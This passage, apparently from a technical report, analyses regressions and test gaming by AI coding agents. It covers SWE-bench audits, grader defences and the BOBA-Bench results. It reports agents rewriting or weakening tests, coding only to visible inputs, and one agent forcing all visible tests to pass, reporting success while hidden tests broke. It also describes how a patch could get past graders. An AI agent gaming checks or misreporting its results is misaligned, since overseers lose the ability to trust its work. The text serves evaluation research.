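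Only the cases in the last row always need human review. They include both the agent's rewritten decimal-comma test and a proper update of the test that expects "1,299" to raise an error. In both cases, the old test passes on the old code and fails on the new code, and the new test does the reverse. Running these tests again can't distinguish the two cases, because the difference depends on what the customer asked for.

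As with choosing the P2P set, a test edit is justified only if the request requires a different result for the same input. This rule permits the edit to the "1,299" test, but the agent should restore the "12,50" test and fix its code. A reviewer who can see the request and both expected results side by side can usually decide quickly. A language model could make a first pass, but the poor detection rates on SWE-bench are a reason not to leave the decision to it.

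Some tests don't have all four results. If the agent deleted or skipped an old test, the reviewer can still run the saved version on the new code, and should treat a failure as a regression unless the request explains it. A test the agent added for the requested behaviour should fail on the old code, like any F2P test. If the patch renamed a function, an old test may not run until someone updates the name in it, leaving the expected result unchanged.

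The comparison can also miss a weakened test. Edits in the first row of the table are worth reading even though every run passed, because one may have left a test that will miss the next regression. The comparison can't detect coding to the test at all, because the old tests do pass on the new code.

The check also misses stale tests, since nobody has edited them and they pass on both versions. Shang and colleagues tried a simple program that lists every test importing a changed class and using something the change touched. It found 59.1% of the stale tests, compared with an average of 42.2% for the agents. However, across all the tasks it also listed more than 39,000 tests that needed no update, far too many for anyone to review. When a request changes existing behaviour, it is more practical to ask the agent which passing tests cover that behaviour and whether they would fail if it changed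 back.

### What each defence leaves open

Benchmarks can't have a person review every edited test, so they rely on automatic safeguards. The most direct one is to restore the original test files before grading. Zhong and colleagues let agents read the tests but undid any edits when scoring. Agents could still use the tests to guide their work, so they did about as well on normal tasks as before. Restoring the files was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, but it could not stop agents from writing code just to pass the tests.

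A grader should restore the shared helper code, stored data and settings that tests depend on, as well as the test files themselves. Restoring only the test files can miss edits that affect the results. Restoring everything also undoes legitimate updates. This does no harm in SWE-bench, because the harness uses the developers' updated tests. In everyday work, the old version of a legitimately changed test will fail after the restoration, and the reviewer has to recognise that the change was legitimate.

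Hiding tests helps prevent coding to the test, because an agent can't tailor its code to inputs it has never seen. A hidden test on "8,75" would expose a patch that special-cases only "12,50". When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer normal tasks. P2P tests are especially awkward to hide because most of them are already in the repository. A grader would have to remove them, and the agent then couldn't use them to catch its own regressions. It is probably better to leave the old tests visible and hide a small extra set with different inputs.

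*SpecBench* (2026) uses such an arrangement to measure coding to the test. It has 30 large tasks, from data parsers to operating system kernels, each with a visible test suite and a held-out one. Agents did better on the visible tests, and the gap grew with task complexity. Some of that gap may come from honest mistakes that the visible tests were too weak to catch, rather than from cheating.

A separate grading container removes anything the agent changed outside its patch, such as an altered copy of the test program. But the grader still has to run the patch's code to test it, and that code could interfere with the results from inside the new container.

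This is why SWE-bench checks the log against the test command's exit code. If the command ends with an error code but the log shows no failed test, the harness rejects the whole run. The check is useful only when the suite would otherwise pass. In the shop's suite, the currency test always fails, which already accounts for the error code, so the check would not catch a false "pass" for another test.

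If absent tests count as failures, an agent gains nothing by deleting a test or stopping it from running. SWE-bench exempts six JavaScript projects from this rule. In those projects, a patch could have received full marks because the browser failed to start, so the harness also rejects a run if it finds no test results and no sign that the suite ran.

Skipped tests are a weaker point, because the harness counts a skipped F2P test as failed but a skipped P2P test as maintained. Every P2P test ran and passed in both labelling runs, so if one is skipped after the agent's patch in the same environment, the patch is a likely cause. Some skips are harmless, for example when a test needs a service that is unavailable that day. A stricter grader could rerun the tests on the old code and accept a skip only if the test is skipped there too.

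## What a pass can miss and when a failure is a false alarm

The verdict on a patch can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with the tests. A missed regression is damage that no P2P test detects, so the patch passes when it should fail. A false alarm is a failed test that doesn't reflect a fault in the patch. Apart from those caused by flaky tests and faulty environments, most known false alarms come from F2P tests that require something not in the request.

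### Regressions that the rest of the suite would catch

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers' pull request changed, so the easiest way to look for missed regressions is to run the others. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, did this for 877 patches that three agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified and that passed the official grading. They ran every test file in each project with the agent's patch and again with the reference fix, and looked for tests that failed only with the patch. They reran those tests 20 times with the reference fix to exclude flaky ones, and ignored tests of coding style, such as a check for trailing spaces.

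Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test that the reference fix passed. One of them changed how Django encodes session data in an older format. It passed the tests in the touched files but failed a test in another file, apparently because Django's existing decoder could not read the new output. Excluding these 68 patches lowers the three agents' resolution rates by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. A team can avoid errors of this kind by running tests that already exist.

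### Damage that no developer had tested for

Wang and colleagues built a tool, PatchDiff, to find faults that the whole test suite misses. It looks for functions that the developers' tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. It then gives a language model the agent's patch and the reference fix, and asks the model for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. The tool keeps a test only if it passes all 20 runs with one patch and fails at least one of 20 runs with the other. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%).

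One of the 260 is a patch for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy rejects geometric points with imaginary coordinates. A user reported that when SymPy's automatic evaluation was off, creating the point (1, 2) crashed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". In that mode, the function that extracts the imaginary part of a number always returns something Python treats as true, so the check rejected ordinary points too.

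The reference fix keeps the check but raises the error only if the imaginary part is definitely not zero. The patch by CodeStory, one of the three agents, skips the check whenever evaluation is off. Both changes let the user create (1, 2) and pass SWE-bench's tests. PatchDiff's test used the point (i, 1) with evaluation off. The reference fix correctly raises the error, while CodeStory's patch creates the invalid point.

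A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix isn't always wrong, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, because the issue didn't say what should happen in the case where the two patches differed. The 22 wrong patches consisted of:

- 11 regressions, including the SymPy patch
- six partial fixes, which failed on some of the inputs that the issue was about
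- three patches with an unnecessary change, such as a repeated line that put duplicate items in a list
- two patches with plain coding errors

The regressions and the unnecessary changes are side effects, and they make up 14 of the 22. Running all the developers' tests would have caught only half of the 22.

Extrapolating from the sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the accepted patches were wrong. That estimate treats all 51 undecided cases as correct. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. The true rate is probably between the two, and the range is wide mainly because of vague issues, which more testing can't fix.

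Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, counted missed regressions more directly. They collected 1,854 patches that had passed all the tests, written by a small open model for tasks from the SWE-Gym training collection. A patch counted as a missed regression only if two language models judged it wrong and a script gave the same output on the unpatched code and with the reference fix, but a different output with the patch. By this standard, 484 patches (26.1%) had broken something.

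Two of the researchers checked 15 of the 484 patches without knowing the verdicts. One judged ten of them wrong and the other 12, so the true share may be closer to a fifth. It could also be higher, because both models labeled another 172 patches wrong but produced no working script to prove it. The model that wrote the patches has only nine billion parameters. A frontier model would presumably do less damage, but the tests would be no better at detecting it.

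Weak F2P tests also let wrong patches through. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, and found 36 tasks with insufficient tests and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had accepted. In one task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing values in two columns, x and y. The original test removed values from the same rows of both columns. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately, which works in that case but raises an error if only x has a missing value. A larger P2P set wouldn't have caught this, because the patch was an incomplete fix, not a regression.

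Researchers in automated program repair found the same problem a decade earlier. According to Wang and colleagues, Qi and others (2015) found that most of the machine-written patches that passed their tests amounted to deleting the functionality in question. The patch that made a web server refuse every POST request is one example. Wang and colleagues also cite Martinez and others (2015), who judged only 11 of 84 accepted patches correct. Those rates shouldn't be applied to current agents, because the older tools searched for any edit that passed the tests, whereas an agent on SWE-bench doesn't see the tests that grade it.

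### Correct patches that fail

A false alarm is likely when a test checks something that the agent had no way of knowing. For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
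| The tests check functionality missing from the description | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has the first flaw. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue doesn't mention, so a correct patch that uses another name fails with an import error. A SymPy task has the second flaw. The developers' pull request fixed three problems in one function and included tests for all three, but the agent receives a description of only one. OpenAI reports that models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

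OpenAI's figure of 59.4% covers only tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to be flawed than the benchmark's other tasks. In a sample from SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues found that 74% of the tasks their model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. OpenAI's percentages correspond to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. This is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't examine the other 362 tasks in this audit. Epoch AI, a research group, judged the error rate of the whole benchmark to be relatively low.

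SWE-Bench Pro is no better, with an estimated 30% or so of its tasks broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the July 2026 audit behind that estimate. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). This audit also examined only suspect tasks, but its percentages are of all 731, so any broken tasks that the filter missed would raise them.

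Some of these broken tasks have weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' review put the figure at 4.1%. The 30% of tasks that are broken is therefore not the share of failures that are unfair.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then repaired 391 of the tasks and removed 89. They removed 16 of those because the F2P list named a whole test file instead of individual tests, so any unrelated or flaky failure in that file would have made a correct patch fail. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so any false alarms left can affect very few of its patches.

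### Why most false alarms come from fail-to-pass tests

Both examples above involve F2P tests, but OpenAI's audits don't give separate figures for the two sets of tests. Zhang and colleagues do. They had two language models compare every check in the F2P tests with the issue. If a check seemed unfair, an agent wrote a reasonable alternative fix and ran the tests on it. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had an F2P test that rejected such a fix. They found only three tasks with P2P tests that wrongly required the old behaviour.

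The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers checked every F2P test but examined a P2P test only when it rejected a patch that had passed all the F2P tests. Still, 98.3% of the alternative fixes passed every P2P test, which would be surprising if unfair P2P tests were common.

The difference arises because a P2P test checks existing behaviour, which an agent can find in the code and often in the test itself, whereas an F2P test may depend on a name or wording that the developers chose while writing their fix. One pandas task requires a warning when a program uses an outdated kind of input, without specifying the warning's wording. In one batch of eight attempts, every patch added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the developers' sentence passed. Four of the other six failed only the wording test.

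After Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the descriptions of 154 tasks, their model solved each task in 2.1 more of its eight attempts on average. For one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successful attempts from zero to seven. The average didn't change on 92 unchanged tasks that they measured again.

A failed P2P test is stronger evidence against a patch than a failed F2P test, provided the P2P test isn't flaky and the request didn't change the behaviour it checks. This makes P2P tests fairly useful to a team that wants to know whether an agent causes damage.

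P2P lists can contain clerical errors. *UTBoost* (Yu et al.) reports that SWE-bench's log parser mishandled test results that ran over two lines. In one Django task, the P2P list included "Regression for #9362", which was a comment from the log, not the name of a test. Correcting the parser revealed annotation errors in 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 79 patches that the old parser had wrongly passed.

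### What maintainers say about patches that pass

Another way to check the tests is to ask the people who maintain the code. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of the patches, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a patch came from an AI or a person.

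Reviewers also disagree with one another, so METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. Relative to that baseline, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Replacing the automatic verdict with the maintainers' decisions lowered the models' scores by an average of 24 percentage points.

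The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't do its job, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. METR shows the split in a chart but doesn't state the figures. An engineer at the software company Azul, interviewed in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), observed that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code. Failures of core functionality were more common, and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that they accounted for "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections.

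The review was not designed to find regressions, so its results don't show that the P2P tests had already removed nearly all of them. The maintainers couldn't run any tests, because the old versions of the code no longer worked with the projects' automatic checks. They had to spot breakage by reading, and they knew that the patch had passed a grader. A patch that failed to solve the issue and also broke something would appear under only one reason. Wang and colleagues ran code to find differences, and regressions were the largest group among the patches they were sure were wrong.

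The other 31 of the 296 patches, covering 27 issues, had failed the tests. The maintainers found only one issue where a valid patch had failed. That is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but METR didn't choose these patches at random, and 27 issues is a small sample. In an earlier, smaller study from 2025, METR reviewed four patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had passed the developers' tests. One still lacked core functionality, and none was ready to merge, mostly because tests and documentation were missing.

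### Planting faults to see what the tests catch

A team can measure how many regressions its own P2P set is likely to miss. The method is called mutation testing and dates from the 1970s. It works like this:

1. Start from a version of the code on which every P2P test passes.
2. Plant one small fault, for example by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign or deleting a line.
3. Run the P2P set. If any test fails, the set has caught the fault.
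4. Remove the fault, plant another and repeat, ideally a few hundred times.
5. Leave out the changes that make no difference to the program's behaviour, and work out what share of the rest the tests caught.

The result is an estimate of the set's sensitivity. Here are four changes to the original `parse_price`, which the shop checks with two P2P tests:

| Planted change | Test on "4.99" | Test on "12,50" | Result |
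|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every comma | passes | fails | caught |
| Ignore everything after the decimal mark | fails | fails | caught |
| Ignore a minus sign, so a refund becomes a charge | passes | passes | missed |
| Remove spaces at the ends twice instead of once | passes | passes | no real change, so left out |

The tests caught two of three real faults, or 67%. The missed one also tells the shop which test to write next.

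Now suppose that a larger P2P set catches 70% of the planted faults, and that 10% of an agent's patches fail at least one P2P test. If the set also catches 70% of the patches that really break something, then

true regression rate = observed rate / sensitivity = 10% / 0.7 ≈ 14%

so about four patches in 100 would cause damage that nobody has noticed. The calculation depends on three assumptions.

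It assumes first that every failure is a real regression. If correct patches also fail with probability f, the formula becomes

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (sensitivity − f)

In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, about 2% of alternative fixes failed a P2P test. Setting f to 2% lowers the estimate from 14% to 12%.

The second assumption is that agents' mistakes are as easy to detect as planted ones, but they may well be harder. A swapped sign often produces obviously wrong results, whereas CodeStory's SymPy patch works for every ordinary point. If the set catches only half of the patches that do damage, the true rate is 20%. But a patch with several faults is more likely to fail at least one test than one with a single planted fault.

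The third assumption fails whenever the agent runs the same P2P tests before it submits. Suppose 14% of its drafts break something, the tests catch 70% of those, and the agent repairs every one they catch. The observed and corrected rates are then both zero, although about 4% of the submitted patches still break something that the tests can't detect. To estimate the true rate, a team needs tests that the agent hasn't used.

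The figures from Wang and colleagues allow a rough comparison with real faults. They estimate that 11% of the 877 patches, or about 97, were wrong. The projects' full test suites caught 68 of these, which is also 70%. But this counts only patches that had already passed SWE-bench's smaller selection of tests, and the share caught would fall to about 25% if all the undecided patches were wrong.

Planted faults can also help improve the tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had a language model write plausible but faulty versions of the reference fixes in SWE-bench Verified, keep those that passed the existing tests, and write new tests to reject them. (Since these faults all pass by design, they can't be used to measure sensitivity.) These new tests, along with others for code that the old tests never ran, strengthened the checks on about half the tasks. Of 11,041 patches by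 leading agents that passed the old tests, the new ones rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

But stricter tests also bring more false alarms. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the first version of the new tests depended on details of the reference fix in 53 of the 500 tasks. The researchers revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation, but some unfair ones seem to have remained. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) rechecked a sample of patches for Django tasks. Of 60 patches that the strengthened tests had rejected, eight were correct, and seven of those had been rejected because the test checked a detail that the issue didn't specify. Of 30 that had passed, three were wrong. The strengthened tests are clearly better at catching wrong patches, but they make both kinds of error,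 so a figure like 19.8% could be too high or too low.

### Checking more inputs than anyone has written tests for

To write an ordinary test, someone has to choose an input and write down the correct output. Differential testing doesn't require the correct output, because it runs two versions of the code on the same inputs and reports every difference. PatchDiff compares the agent's patch with the reference fix. When there is no reference fix, the natural comparison is with the base version.

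For `parse_price`, the shop could run the old and new functions on every price from last month's supplier files. The result for "1,299" changes from a crash to 1299, as the customer asked. But the result for "12,50" changes from 12.5 to 1250, and the results for thousands of similar prices change in the same way. The comparison reveals this problem even if nobody anticipated it. A person, or a tool like Testora, still has to decide which differences the request justifies.

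This comparison works best when the function always gives the same output for the same input and doesn't alter anything else. Times, random numbers and the order of unsorted items produce meaningless differences. If the code sends e-mails or writes to a database, the comparison needs a harmless copy of those systems. The old behaviour may also be wrong, in which case a difference is an improvement.

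The choice of inputs matters as much as the number. Wang and colleagues compared PatchDiff with two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 patches. PatchDiff found a difference from the reference fix in 56 of them, and the other tools found none. Much of that gap comes from crashes and set-up problems in the two generators, so it is weak evidence about their approach. But PatchDiff also had the advantage of aiming its tests at the code that the patch changed, which any team can do.

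Property-based testing removes the need to choose individual inputs. The developer states a rule that should hold for all inputs of some kind, and a tool such as the Python library Hypothesis generates hundreds of examples to try to break it. For the shop, a suitable rule is that when any price below 1,000 is written with a decimal comma and two decimals, `parse_price` returns the same price. The agent's patch fails this test almost at once. Hypothesis then looks for a simpler failing input and would probably report something like "0,01", which the patched function parses as 1.

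A rule like this can serve as a P2P test if it holds both on the base version and after the reference fix, and it covers 100,000 prices instead of one. The team should use the same sequence of random inputs every time it grades, because otherwise the test may become flaky. Finding rules that are both true and useful is harder. "The result is never negative" is easy to write, but it is false if the shop records refunds, and the agent's patch would pass it.

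### What functional tests ignore

All these methods compare what a program returns, so they miss any harm a patch does without changing that. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists problems that a passing patch can introduce, including unnecessary complexity, duplicated logic, fragile assumptions, poor error handling and higher resource use. The P2P tests would still pass if a new `parse_price` returned the right answer for every price but took 50 times as long, or wrote customers' details to a public log.

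Some of these requirements can be tested too. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turned demands that maintainers had made in code review, such as compatibility with existing uses, into separate executable tests, and many patches that passed the functional tests failed them. Speed is also fairly easy to check by timing the old and new versions on the same P2P tests and investigating any large increase in running time, although small test inputs can hide a slowdown that appears only with real data.

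Security flaws are harder to catch with tests, because attackers look for inputs that nobody thought to test. A patch that builds a database query from a customer's search text may work for every normal search and still let a stranger read the whole customer list. Tools that scan code for known weaknesses catch some of these faults. Passing P2P tests are a poor reason to skip a security review of code that handles logins, payments or personal data.

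## How often current agents break working behaviour

On a single request, current agents usually keep more than 90% of the old tests passing, but small losses add up over successive requests. When ten agents each worked through series of 20 requests on the same code, six broke a working test in more than a third of their attempts.

### Broken tests after a single request

*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested seven agents on 120 tasks, each of which requires changes to two or more related repositories. In one task, the agent has to add the same rule to a company's software kits for Go, Python and Ruby. Half of the tasks are bug fixes and half are new features, and together they have 22,139 P2P tests. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in two agent programs, Codex CLI and Claude Code, and the other models ran in Claude Code.

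| Agent | P2P tests still passing, bug fixes | P2P tests still passing, features | Repositories with every P2P test passing | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex CLI) | 99.9% | 98.0% | 91.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Claude Code) | 99.7% | 87.4% | 85.1% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.8% | 88.0% | 91.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.9% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.6% | 94.7% | 85.1% | 26.7% |
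| Qwen 3.8 Max | 98.8% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 93.8% | 92.7% | 84.2% | 20.0% |

Across all tasks, between 92.8% and 98.8% of the pass-to-pass tests still passed. Every agent broke a larger share of these tests when it added features than when it fixed bugs. The developers' own patches were larger for features than for bug fixes, and an agent that edits more code has more chances to break working code.

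A typical regression came from connecting old code to new code. In one task, an agent had to move part of Symfony, a PHP web framework, to a new function for creating objects. The agent made the switch but passed on the new function's error messages unchanged, so existing code no longer received the Symfony errors it expected.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 in Codex CLI each kept every old test passing in 91% of repositories. In the repositories where they did break tests, Opus 5 broke about 1,600 in total and GPT-5.6 about 260.

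Gemini breaks working behaviour least often, but it also solves the fewest tasks. In just over half of its failed runs, it identified the necessary change but never made it, so it had little chance to break anything.

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) reports a figure that looks much worse, with between 44% and 65% of the seven agents' failed attempts also breaking at least one existing test. The benchmark has 199 tasks, nearly all of them new features, in a single codebase called Scorch, which compiles calculations on large grids of numbers into fast code. Many of the tasks require edits to shared parts of the compiler, where one mistake can affect many operations. The task descriptions also told the agents not to run the test suite, so they lost their usual chance to notice the damage.

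The figure covers only failed attempts, and any attempt that broke an old test counts as failed. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had the lowest share among its failed attempts, broke old tests on 28% of all 199 tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest, did so on 45%.

Reporting regressions as a share of failures, rather than of all tasks, can also hide progress. Claude Opus 4.6 broke existing tests on 27% of all tasks, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, did so on 16%. Yet regressions made up about 47% of the older model's failures and about 45% of the newer one's, because the newer model also had fewer failures of other kinds.

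With GPT-5.5, 117 patches passed the whole suite. Another 19 passed every test the agent wrote for its own feature but broke an older test.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with 100 P2P tests each. It fails 40 of the tasks, and in 20 of those 40 it breaks one P2P test. Then 99.8% of the P2P tests still pass, while 20% of all attempts and 50% of failed attempts caused a regression. Because the same agent can produce all three figures, the 93–99% from Wang and colleagues and the 44–65% from Yan and Kjolstad can't show which group of agents was safer. The two benchmarks also used different models, codebases and instructions, so even converting the figures to the same unit would not make them comparable.

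### Twenty requests on the same code

An agent that works on a project for weeks builds on its own earlier changes, including the faulty ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, from November 2026, is the largest of these studies of the effects. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each, based on the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Language models wrote each request from the tests the developers had added, without seeing the developers' code.

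For each chain, the agent works as follows:

1. It receives the first request and a copy of the project, edits the code, runs whatever tests it likes, and submits.
2. A grader in a separate container runs the hidden tests for that request, the hidden tests for all earlier requests, and the project's original tests.
3. The agent learns nothing about the result. It receives the next request in a new conversation, on the code it left behind.
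4. This continues for all 20 requests, whatever fails along the way.

The grader detects regressions by running the same tests on the code before and after the agent's changes. If the tests for the new request fail, the agent has missed the request. The same submission can also cause regressions.

Ten agents attempted every chain eight times. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test. It counts as clean if the agent also got every request right the first time and never broke a passing test.

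| Model | Complete | Clean | A passing test broke at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
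| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains, although they completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time. The best agent broke a passing test in 23% of its attempts and the worst in 43%.

These rates also depend on the program that gives the model its tools, so it is safer to treat a regression rate as belonging to a model and a program together. All the figures in the table come from runs in one simple program, mini-swe-agent. When the researchers ran GLM-5.3-Flash on 58 of the chains in three other programs with more tools, its regression rate rose from 26% to between 36% and 62%. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect on feature tasks, where GPT-5.6 broke 2% of the old tests in Codex CLI and almost 13% in Claude Code.

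Half of the projects are small, with fewer than about 425 lines of code at the start of their first chain. It isn't clear whether agents would do better or worse on larger projects. A larger project has more existing behaviour to break, but each edit touches a smaller part of it.

### How a small failure rate adds up

A chain stays clean only if the agent gets all 20 requests right. If it fails each request with the same probability h, independently of the others, then

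share of clean chains = (1 − h)²⁰

The agents had their first failure at a rate of 3% to 6% per request, depending on the model. A constant rate of 3% would leave 54% of chains without a failure, and a rate of 6% would leave 29%. The observed range was 56% to 28%, so a constant rate fits the results well.

That failure rate includes missed requests as well as regressions. The same reasoning gives a rough rate for regressions alone. If an agent breaks something on a share p of its requests, then

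share of chains with a broken test = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰

The value of p is about 1.3% for the best agent's 23% and about 2.8% for the worst agent's 43%. A developer who reviewed a few dozen requests from the best agent might easily see no regression. If the same rates held for 100 requests, the best agent would break something in 73% of projects and the worst in 94%.

Real failures aren't independent. When two agents both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 45% of the time, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Some requests are much harder than others, and a project with few hard requests should do better than the formula predicts. The failure rate also didn't tend to fall later in a chain. A steady rate is enough to explain the decline in clean chains, without agents getting worse as they go. This fits SWE-Milestone, where regressions built up faster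 than the agents repaired them.

### What the agents broke

The researchers measured how often trouble begins with a regression by looking at the first failure in each chain, when everything before it still worked. A language model read each case and classified the cause as a regression in 37% to 55% of first failures, depending on the agent. These classifications aren't very reliable, since two such models had agreed on the exact cause in only 55% of an earlier sample. But the test results alone give a similar range of 39% to 52%.

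In 38.5% of first failures, the tests for the new request all passed and only older behaviour broke. A grader that ran only fail-to-pass tests would have accepted these submissions.

The agents mostly broke their own earlier work. In 624 (85%) of the 731 first failures that included a regression, the agent broke a test belonging to an earlier request in the same chain. The most recent request with a broken test was typically three requests back, and at least five back in about a third of cases.

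The agents were at a disadvantage because they had no memory of the earlier requests and couldn't see the tests for them. In most real projects, tests for earlier features stay in the repository. In a separate experiment, the researchers started each next request from code that had passed every earlier check. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 completed 4 to 5 percentage points more of these requests when the earlier requests' tests were visible in the repository. Part of that gain may have come from names and conventions that the tests revealed. Still, the regression rates in the table are probably somewhat higher than a team would see if it kept a test for every request.

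The agents ran at least one test before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run missed the request almost as often (8.3%) as submissions overall (8.6%). *FeatureArc* found similar results.

In one case, a well-meant repair caused a regression in lkml, a Python library that reads and writes a data-modelling language. The second and third requests in the chain had the agent write certain dictionaries as a name followed by an opening brace, with no colon. The fourth request was only for a new function to write lists. Claude Fable 5 added it, ran the project's tests and found two failures. Both tests predated the chain and still required the colon.

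The agent checked and found that both tests had also failed before its edit, and it described the problem as "outside my segment". It still added the colon so that every visible test would pass, and reported that all 87 did. The new function was correct, but two hidden tests from the second and third requests now failed. The other nine agents did not change the dictionaries on their first attempts, and they passed.

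The benchmark is partly responsible, because the developers had updated those two tests and the agent had only the obsolete versions. But real repositories also contain obsolete tests. In this chain, the agent happened to undo the damage three requests later.

### Few breakages were repaired

Across all ten agents' first attempts, 12,401 tests failed at some point because the agent either missed a request or caused a regression. Only 27% of them ever passed again, usually within one or two requests. Tests still failing after that generally failed until the end.

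Unrepaired faults also made later work harder. On average, the next request failed about twice as often when the existing code already had a fault. Some of that difference could be because hard requests come in clusters, so the researchers had three of the agents attempt the same requests again, starting from the developers' correct code. Kimi K3 failed 5.6% of the requests when it started from the correct code, compared with 25.0% when it started from its own faulty code. The difference was 15 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 9 for Claude Fable 5, although the Fable 5 difference could be due to chance.

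The agents did almost as well building on their own earlier code as on the developers' code, provided their own code had passed its checks. On average, they completed one percentage point fewer requests with their own code, and the largest gap was 3.6 points.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found larger gaps with older models. They removed the bodies of selected functions from a project, had an agent rewrite them, and kept the result only if it passed all the P2P tests. An agent then tried to resolve a real issue in that code and, separately, in the developers' original code. In most comparisons it did worse on the agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points, though in a few it did slightly better.

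Ordinary measures of code complexity generally didn't explain the gap. The clearest warning signs were small differences in how the rewritten functions checked their inputs and handled errors. The agents had changed behaviour that no P2P test covered, and the changes caused trouble only when somebody built on the code. The newer models in BOBA-Bench may get such details right more often, but the two studies also used different projects and tests, so the smaller gap isn't firm evidence of progress.

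### What a warning from outside can and can't do

The researchers also tested a simple remedy. If a request's test was failing after any of the first 19 requests, they told the agent that external verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code before the next request. They didn't say which test had failed or why.

Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, and individual agents gained between 1 and 22 percentage points. The share of newly failing tests that passed again after the next request rose from a range of 8–30% to a range of 28–60%.

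But the share of chains in which a passing test broke also rose for all ten agents, by 3 to 9 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5.5, completion rose from 67% to 74% and the regression rate from 21% to 26%. Each repair is another edit that can break something else. The agent also made each repair in a new conversation, so it first had to figure out how its own code worked.

In an earlier version of the experiment, where the agent kept its conversation, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their missed requests after the bare message and about 46% when the message also named the failing tests. Repeating the bare message took about three rounds to reach the same rate. When a P2P test fails, it is therefore better to give the agent the test's name than to say only that something is wrong.

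When the researchers told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that correct work had failed, the agents usually changed something, but they broke the code less than 2% of the time. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points, while rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of checking. Flaky tests are therefore tolerable in such a feedback loop only if they rarely fail correct work.

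Asking a second agent to review the code was no substitute for tests. Each of the ten models reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones, and could write and run its own tests. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

### Regressions over months of project history

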